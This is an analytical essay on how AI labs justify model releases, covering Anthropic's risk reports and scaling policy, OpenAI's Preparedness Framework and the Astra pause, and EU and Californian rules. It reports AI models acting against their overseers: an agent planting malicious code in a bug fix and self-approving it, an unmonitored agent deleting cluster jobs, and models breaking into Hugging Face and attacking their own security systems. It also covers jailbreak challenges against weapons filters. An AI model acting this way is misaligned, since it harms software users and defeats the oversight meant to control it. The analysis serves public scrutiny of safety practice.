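| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Readers have counted these changes differently, partly because Anthropic had called the risk from automated research "very low" in its February summary but "low" in the section itself. Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for known weapons after finding that some contractors had used its models without the usual biology filters.

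The misalignment rating drew the most attention. The UK AI Security Institute had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is, describes ten runs in which a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve it. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

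The benefits section did become broader. Mowshowitz's summary has about a dozen entries, and several concern decisions that plausibly disadvantaged Anthropic: delaying a powerful model called Mythos Preview, keeping to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and opposing a federal override of state AI laws. February's examples were mostly programmes, tools and research. The decisions that disadvantaged Anthropic are better evidence for its case because a less careful company might have decided differently, whereas almost any large AI company might offer charities a discount.

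Anthropic made much the same argument as before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company again concluded that it passed a societal cost-benefit test, and acknowledged that the balance could shift as its systems became more capable. Neither Benzinga nor Mowshowitz describes Anthropic weighing any particular extra benefit against the higher risk ratings. Both the list of good deeds and the risks grew, but a reader cannot tell from these accounts how much good it takes to outweigh the risks.

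Anthropic came closer to a full justification in its account of holding back the Mythos models. Its tests before release showed a leap in offensive cyber ability. According to ai.rud.is, the company could have released the model and documented the risk, but instead it published its evidence, started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, and waited for the Fable 5 safeguards before a general release. That account includes a purpose, an alternative, a group who benefit and a condition for ending the restriction. Readers can easily infer the drawbacks for everyone who had to wait. Because Anthropic had given its reasons, the blogger could challenge them with the specific claim that equally capable models such as GLM 5.3 were already freely available. If true, this would weaken the case for keeping Mythos 5 itself invitation-only.

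Mowshowitz liked the August report overall and was grateful that Anthropic had disclosed so many embarrassing mistakes. He was less impressed by the benefits section, and wasn't sure it belonged in the report, but was willing to let the company include it. He summed up its argument as "You should see the other guy". He could see both sides of Anthropic's conclusion that it passes its own test, but wrote that "they would think that" and that the company obviously could not be objective.

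Mowshowitz's doubt about whether the benefits section belongs seems mistaken. If Anthropic claims to pass a cost-benefit test, it has to state the benefits somewhere, because otherwise the claim would rest on low risk alone. His point about objectivity is stronger, but it applies just as much to the risk ratings. He was himself inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". Outsiders check the risk analysis, but mostly not the benefits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of a risk report, but had not done so for this one. Such a review could include an economist, or a competitor's former policy chief, who might know whether other labs copied Anthropic's practices.

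The blogger at ai.rud.is had a different complaint, that labels such as "low" were the least interesting content, and preferred the incidents, such as the agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster while nobody was monitoring it. Experts can learn from these specific claims about a real system, which are almost entirely about implementation. If the most attentive readers are security specialists who want to know what broke, a lab has good reason to write more about that.

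### How much "low" can justify

Anthropic kept the benefits section brief on the grounds that current risks were low. Low risk is a good reason for the makers of most products not to argue that those products should exist. But most products can't kill millions of people, and even a low probability of a disaster that large can mean a large expected harm.

Anthropic's August figures on new biological weapons allow a rough calculation. According to Mowshowitz, the company put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20%. Its overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The separate figures give exactly that range if there are ten such groups:

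- low end: 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000
- high end: 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50

Anthropic also wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company thought a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At the high end, the chance is about 0.2% a year, which at ten times the damage is equivalent to a 2% yearly chance of another COVID-19. If a 1% chance means $200 billion a year in expected damages, this comes to $400 billion a year.

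These estimates cover the whole danger, not just Anthropic's share. As an illustration, if Anthropic's models raised the probability by a tenth even with their filters on, the added expected cost would be between $100 million and $40 billion a year. Anthropic rated this risk "low, with substantial uncertainty", and the uncertainty matters more than the "low" rating. The benefits of research tools and discounts might outweigh a cost of $100 million. Outweighing $40 billion would take a larger benefit, most plausibly a real reduction in the danger from other labs, which is the benefit Anthropic offers the least measurement of.

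The true increase may be far smaller than a tenth, or close to zero. Mowshowitz thought several of Anthropic's probabilities were too low. The calculation suggests that when the possible disaster is this large, a low risk doesn't mean the benefits need little discussion. It can't show whether Anthropic should have released anything.

Labs sometimes leave out their reasons for not releasing a model. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that its staff were using heavily. The company had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. Mowshowitz could think of several other good reasons not to release it. The model might be too specialised for customers, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors catch up. An AI analyst quoted by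 Axios, who goes by ChrisGPT, was more worried about what Anthropic might do with the model in private, since a company that kept developing while others slowed down would probably reach human-level AI first.

Each explanation implies a different alternative to using Model 2 in-house. If the model is merely specialised, the alternative is releasing a product that few people would buy. If it is dangerous, the alternative is not using it at all. Anthropic held a review before staff began using the model. By Mowshowitz's account, the review was much shorter than usual and consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and the company first tried the model where it had better controls. People outside the company cannot tell which alternatives its staff raised or why they rejected them.

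## Safety policies and disclosure laws: what they require to be justified

A lab that settled its release conditions before building a model would have less to explain at each release. The labs wrote their first frontier safety policies with this in mind. Anthropic has since replaced some of its fixed conditions with a duty to explain its decisions, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers contains a similar duty.

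### If-then commitments

In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the original design as one of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The biology rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are a typical example:

1. The lab sets a threshold. A model counts as "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
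2. Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards. OpenAI must secure a High model against theft while developing it, and must have strong protections against misuse before releasing it.
3. Adequate safeguards bring permission to proceed. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If it is confident that they do, it can recommend release, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

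The best argument for this design is that it lets a lab decide how much risk to impose on the public before it is under pressure to launch. By the time a model is ready, the lab has spent a lot of money on it, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to launch. People who agreed on a rule two years earlier had less at stake, and an employee who wants a delay can point to the rule instead of arguing the case again in launch week. The rule also lets people cooperate when they disagree about whether AI is worth building, as long as they agree that a model that can help make a biological weapon needs strong safeguards.

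On this view, the lab has already decided to release a model if the safeguards are good enough. This may partly explain why system cards contain so little argument for release and so much testing, which labs use to show that they have met this condition.

Anthropic reports some success with the approach. It had grouped its safeguards into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs). To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, and it activated the full set of protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway, but a rule that blocks a launch could plausibly get engineers assigned to a problem.

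### What the condition leaves open

Meeting the condition justifies a release only if the threshold is in the right place. Both Anthropic and OpenAI worry about AI that speeds up AI research so much that people lose track of the dangers. Under its current policy, Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if the rate of AI progress doubled, AI itself was plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration looked likely. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would make it 81-fold. OpenAI's top level, "Critical", includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

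Each lab has a second criterion, based on AI replacing human researchers. But on speed alone, a lab progressing at three times the old rate could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. Both companies explain the danger clearly, but they don't explain why Anthropic's number should be two or OpenAI's five.

Anthropic has also kept adjusting its thresholds. It revised the one for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May. The July revision addressed a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, but help from AI restores it to that rate. AI has then doubled the pace of research from what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than usual. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the steady pace might continue. The argument is reasonable and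 the company published it, but three revisions in just over three months weaken the claim that a lab has settled the matter well before launch.

Some thresholds include their own baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests a similar baseline, the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from loosening each time another company releases a slightly more dangerous model, but it doesn't measure how much help a safeguard withholds from attackers today.

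OpenAI gives fuller reasons for which dangers it tracks. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI left persuasion out of the framework because it did not fit these criteria, and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. A reader can dispute that decision because the criteria are public.

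Even a perfectly placed threshold would not explain why a lab should build models that reach it. Two models with equally good safeguards get the same permission, even if one helps find new drugs and the other writes slightly better advertisements. Outside the policy, Anthropic's chief executive has answered the larger question of why to build AI at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he entered the field hoping AI would speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because the odds depend on how people build and govern it. This is a good reason to want careful developers, but it doesn't explain why a particular lab should reach a particular threshold this year instead of in 2029.

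It can also be hard to check whether the "if" condition has been met. According to Anthropic, by early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic sensibly applied the safeguards as a precaution. But when a lab can't tell whether a model has met the condition, someone has to make a judgement close to launch, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

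That person also has a motive to say no. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Crossing a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

### From a promise to an explanation

In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, of February 2026, no longer contained that commitment. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic updated its list of versions on 2 December.

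| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central promise | No training or deployment of a dangerous model without safeguards that keep risks acceptable | Some safeguards whatever other labs do, and stricter ones recommended for the whole industry |
| Less careful rivals | A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards | Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone |
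| Model theft by states | Stronger security required at a higher safety level | Stronger security recommended for the industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would write an "affirmative case" that it had made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold for this ability |
| Benefits | No risk reports | A risk-benefit determination in each risk report, every three to six months |

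Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one lab pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace, and the lab that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND, an American research organisation, which reported that meeting RAND's own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic decided against keeping the old structure and defining its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, because this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

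The announcement does quite well on the five-item test. It names a purpose and an alternative, and admits that parts of the old plan had failed. It justifies the measure better than the labs usually justify a model.

The new policy replaces the old promise with a requirement that Anthropic explain in each risk report "whether, and if so why" it believes benefits justify the risks it has identified. Strictly, this applies to every model the report covers, though the company may group similar models together. In February it met the requirement with a two-sentence judgment of its work as a whole.

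The clause is weaker than it looks. Anthropic doesn't have to compare its decision with any alternative, and the policy doesn't specify what must happen if Anthropic concludes that the risks are unjustified. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide on development and deployment. They would find it embarrassing to publish a report with that conclusion and then carry on, and the clause may rely on that embarrassment to constrain them.

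Another weakness is that Anthropic could explain why a model's benefits justify its risks months after the public has started to bear those risks. It doesn't publish a risk report with each model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the requirement doesn't mention benefits.

### When other labs' risks become the excuse

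The policy requires more of Anthropic when it wants to rely on marginal risk, the risk its own systems add to what others already pose. An argument from marginal risk can be true and still lead to disaster. Suppose five labs each offer a model that could help a terrorist, who needs only one. The chance of an attack is 5% as long as any of the models is available. Each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the other four would remain. But if all five withdrew, the chance of an attack would fall to zero.

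Anthropic's policy deals with this in two steps. If the company finds that systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, its report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how much that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
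- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then simply receive it. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

These are good requirements. In the example of the five labs, no lab could help by acting alone, so it makes sense to ask what each was doing to get the others to stop. The phrase "if any" also leaves open whether advancing the frontier has any benefit, which is unusual in a company document.

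Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is "high" and whether marginal risk played a major or minor role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and is also one of the two people whose approval is enough if the role was minor.

### Who checks the explanation

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. It must also get one if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

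In a full review, the reviewer must address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The reviewer also judges whether Anthropic's cuts were justified. The reviewer does not have to address benefits, but could dispute claims about them as "key claims", and is free to publish any concern about the report as long as confidential information is protected. But Anthropic chooses reviewers for their experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities, which gives them no special skill in judging whether benefits such as discounts for charities outweigh a risk of catastrophe.

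The rules on independence are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also may not have family members, partners or housemates at the company. Anthropic must consult its board on the choice of reviewer and get the Trust's approval.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The inspector could confirm that a risk report contains a risk-benefit determination, that the right people approved it and that it came out on time, but would not judge whether the determination was sound. This fits what Argyris called single-loop learning, which corrects departures from the rules without reconsidering the rules. Checks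 of procedure are still worth having, because a company that skips its own steps can't be trusted on harder matters, but they can't replace a review of the decision itself.

### What the rewrite gained and lost

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has said that the biggest change in version 3 is the move away from an implied promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, he defended the change by stressing how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and arguing that regulation strong enough to solve the collective action problem looked unlikely.

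Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mostly because it dropped Anthropic's promise to pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while keeping it is a believable signal that the danger is real. They did not expect the same effect from a risk report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends deployment anyway.

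Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the details. The old promise was weaker than many people had thought. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They blamed Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

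They then compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which by its own argument would make it lose its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more. They preferred the third. They also valued the new reports for covering models that a lab uses only internally and for explaining decisions to proceed, which they said no other frontier company did in a structured way.

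Their comparison of the three courses is fair, but Anthropic had other options. Williams and Freund themselves suggested that it could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have depended on what rivals did. They also worried that other labs would copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and pointed out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

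The rewritten policy makes it easier to learn why Anthropic made a decision, because it requires reasons where the old policy mainly required safeguards. But it also makes it harder to predict what the company will do. Outsiders will find it much harder to hold Anthropic to a promise to explain its decisions than to the old promise not to deploy unless certain conditions were met, although the company could invoke an exception to that promise.

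Anthropic has still paused under the new policy. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment requires it. The policy still has some firm if-then rules, but several now depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

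### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, stays closer to the original design. The Safety Advisory Group considers how capable a model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose, but the model's benefits are not among the listed factors. The group can then recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest better ones or different conditions for release. The options do not include advising against a model because it is safe enough but not worth having.

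OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases, along with any other context that was decisive. In principle, this includes any benefit that decided the matter. But a company will tend to publish the reasoning that its own process produces, and OpenAI's process is about whether safeguards are sufficient.

The two companies treat marginal risk differently. If another lab releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly that it is doing so, keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's, and share information to back this up. These conditions set a minimum standard of safety, but OpenAI doesn't have to discuss benefits, whereas Anthropic does. Anthropic's marginal-risk clause sets no minimum, although the company separately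 promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse.

OpenAI's rule for the Critical level was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework did not include that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in its model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of jobs remained paused. OpenAI had worked out the stronger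 requirements for its research systems over the preceding weeks, after another of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

This may well satisfy the wording of the rule, because OpenAI specified safeguards and stopped the work that fell short of them. It also committed substantial computing power to new monitoring, equal by its own estimate to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. But OpenAI specified the safeguards only after the condition requiring them had been met, when it had a valuable model waiting. Still, nobody could have written a good standard for such a model in 2025 without a lot of guesswork. Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer listing the exact controls that future models will need.

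The framework was slower to change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In a post the same day, OpenAI used milder language, promising to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it two days later, still citing the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices.

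Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic structure, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version, before the company externally launches a model that has reached one of these levels, it reviews a safety case meant to show that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Like OpenAI's test, this review is mainly about whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

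### What the law requires

The labs have begun to keep separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's SB 53 and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI's legal document applies to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much smaller disaster than those its own safety policy covers.

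California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, mostly requires large developers to describe what they do. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that sets out how it defines thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, but it does not have to explain why it released the model. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish a justification for the change within 30 days.

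According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act, like the Californian and European rules, requires a published framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

The European Code, published in July 2025, requires more. Signing it is voluntary, and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must justify in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and this justification partly explains the thresholds. For each model, they must also write a Model Report in which they justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail, and describe how they decided to proceed.

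OpenAI has adopted much of this in its governance framework. It promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. It also promises to reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think that a serious incident, further training that changes what the model can do, or something else has materially undermined that conclusion. This is close to the fifth item of the test, what would reverse the decision. Anthropic's February risk report was weak on that item.

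The European requirement still does not cover the whole decision. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm, the strength of the safeguards, and a margin for error. It could do this without mentioning who benefits from the model or what else it might have released. Most people can't say whether a risk is acceptable without knowing what they get for it. For example, they will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying for a heart operation they need, but not for minor cosmetic surgery.

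A regulator could reasonably reply that it is better to leave benefits out. A limit on risk is easier to enforce than a requirement to weigh risks against benefits, and a company allowed to offset risks with benefits can always promise large ones, such as a cure for cancer. Officials with little experience of AI may also be better at spotting a weak safeguard than at estimating the value of a new model. These are serious reasons to judge releases by a fixed limit, but only if the limit is justified, and justifying it requires considering what the public gains by tolerating that much risk.

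Readers outside government may not see the full Model Report, because developers send it to the European Commission's AI Office and the Code doesn't require them to publish all of it. OpenAI says it also publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch. Unless those details include its reasons for proceeding, the public may never see the company's fullest written justification.

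## Safeguards announcements: four decisions examined

In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections without knowing whether the model needed them. In April 2026 it kept a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 and released it in September. By then the company had also started estimating the ages of ChatGPT's users and restricting those who seemed too young. Both companies published their reasons, mostly in posts of a page or two supported by longer documents.

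### ASL-3 as a precaution

Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections, which are for models that could significantly help someone with a basic science background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

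Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, has a "Rationale" section before its description of the protections. The longer report behind it, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), gives two reasons for acting early. The company wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, and it expected to need practice at refining them. The report spends about a page on these reasons, then about thirteen on implementation.

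To build the filters, Anthropic sorted possible uses of the model into three groups: forbidden, acceptable but relevant to weapons, and clearly acceptable. It generated artificial examples of each and used them to train language models that screen requests and answers in real time. At first these filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from them. Slower programs check for harmful conversations afterwards. To protect the model from theft, the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. The model's files are so large that copying them at that speed would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

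Anthropic was most worried about *universal jailbreaks*, tricks that get past the filters on most questions in a field. An attacker would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that works once isn't much use. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic cautioned that the filters it was deploying were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be weaker.

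The safeguards report argues that these measures meet Anthropic's own standard, which requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic takes this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejects a stricter reading, under which the safeguards would have to block every route, because it judges the costs to be out of proportion to the benefits. In interpreting the phrase, Anthropic is also judging whether to have stronger safeguards, but it estimates neither the costs nor the benefits. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post from the time of the launch, pointed out that such policies are voluntary in the United States. Anthropic had therefore both written the standard and decided what would satisfy it.

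The announcement and its two reports do well on the five-item test:

1. **Purpose.** Anthropic names the harm and the kind of person it wants to stop.
2. **Alternatives.** It could have kept its older protections, and it explains why it didn't. It also ruled out the need for the next level up.
3. **Benefits.** The public gets protection that it may turn out to need, and Anthropic gets practice.
4. **Costs.** Some legitimate users will have harmless requests blocked, and the filters need "moderate" extra computing power. Anthropic gives no figure for either.
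5. **Reversal.** If Opus 4 turns out to be below the threshold, Anthropic may remove or adjust the protections.

All five answers concern the decision to add protections. The announcement compares Opus 4 under strong protections with Opus 4 under weaker ones. It treats the release as settled and does not address the objection that Anthropic should finish testing the model's weapons abilities before selling it.

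### Eleven months with the filters off

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025, when it first deployed models with the new protections, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a software flag meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each on average.

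Outside vendors had screened the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor. In its 2025 safeguards report, the company had judged misuse of the exemptions for trusted customers to be an unlikely way around the filters, partly because it vetted those customers by hand. The contractors had much the same exemption, but Anthropic had not vetted them this way.

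Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the others came from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 more chosen at random from the attack exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. People read only 92 transcripts, so this is reassuring as long as Sonnet 5 flagged the right ones.

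None of this counts against the decision to have filters, because Anthropic's reasons for them were as good in April 2026 as they had been a year earlier. But studying those reasons would not have revealed the gap. The 2025 challenge would not have revealed it either, because the participants were measuring how well a filter worked when it was on. Somebody had to list every route to the models and check whether the filters were running on each. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, and it now thinks it more likely that it has other unknown problems of this kind.

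### Keeping Mythos Preview from the public

Anthropic published a 245-page system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, although most people could not use the model. It had started Project Glasswing by offering access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

In a footnote to the card, Anthropic states that its decision against a general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under this safety policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy would therefore have allowed a general release, and Anthropic decided against one for a reason that the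 policy did not cover.

In tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, all without human help. This skill can help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic reasoned that it should give defenders the model first because broad access could speed up attacks.

Anthropic answers the question of whether to release the model in only a few sentences, naming a harm, an alternative (general release) and the people who should benefit. It does not discuss what people outside the programme lost. A small software firm had to wait for others to find the flaws in its software, and everyone else went without a model that was also much better at ordinary programming and research. Nor does Anthropic explain why it chose a short list of partners over a general release with cybersecurity filters,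 though it mentions that it was still developing safeguards for its next general models. It also set no condition for ending the restriction. The August risk report was clearer on this point, but it came after Anthropic had released Fable 5 with filters.

A model can also be in use while access to it is limited. Anthropic's staff had been working with an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the card came out. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review first, which it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. The review dealt with whether internal use would be safe, and the partners' need for a defensive tool is not a reason to use the model for everything else inside the company.

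Later events supported the decision but exposed a fault in how Anthropic carried it out. According to The Next Web, Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. That is a substantial benefit, although its size depends on how many of the flaws the software's owners fixed and how many attackers would otherwise have found. But in April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a weakness to get an API key, a code that lets a program use the company's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model itself. Still, the restriction was meant to let Anthropic decide who could use Mythos Preview, and it didn't fully do that during those two weeks.

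### Pausing Astra, then releasing it

OpenAI paused work because its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing and because of the finding in early August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. It stopped some work immediately after the break-in, before the finding about Astra. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI reported that the latest models it meant to release had been subject to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

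OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI went somewhat further than the framework's rule, which applied to Astra, by also stopping work on other models.

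The August posts explain the pause fairly well. OpenAI wanted to stop its models from reaching systems they had no permission to use, and to catch them quickly if they tried. It admitted to "great cost and delays", most of which it bore itself. Each paused job could restart once it met the new security requirements, and the largest run had to wait for more evidence that the models were behaving as intended. OpenAI said less about alternatives. It continued smaller training runs, but did not explain why it chose this over a complete stop, or over a longer pause for models meant for release.

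Outsiders mostly discussed whether OpenAI had needed to pause and what it would cost. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause. The article also noted that neither company was stopping. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) raised concerns about the cost of the extra monitoring and asked whether OpenAI would make its emergency measures permanent.

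In its post of 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI argued that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards, that OpenAI had built and tested them, and that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Most of the post supports the second claim. For example, in a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

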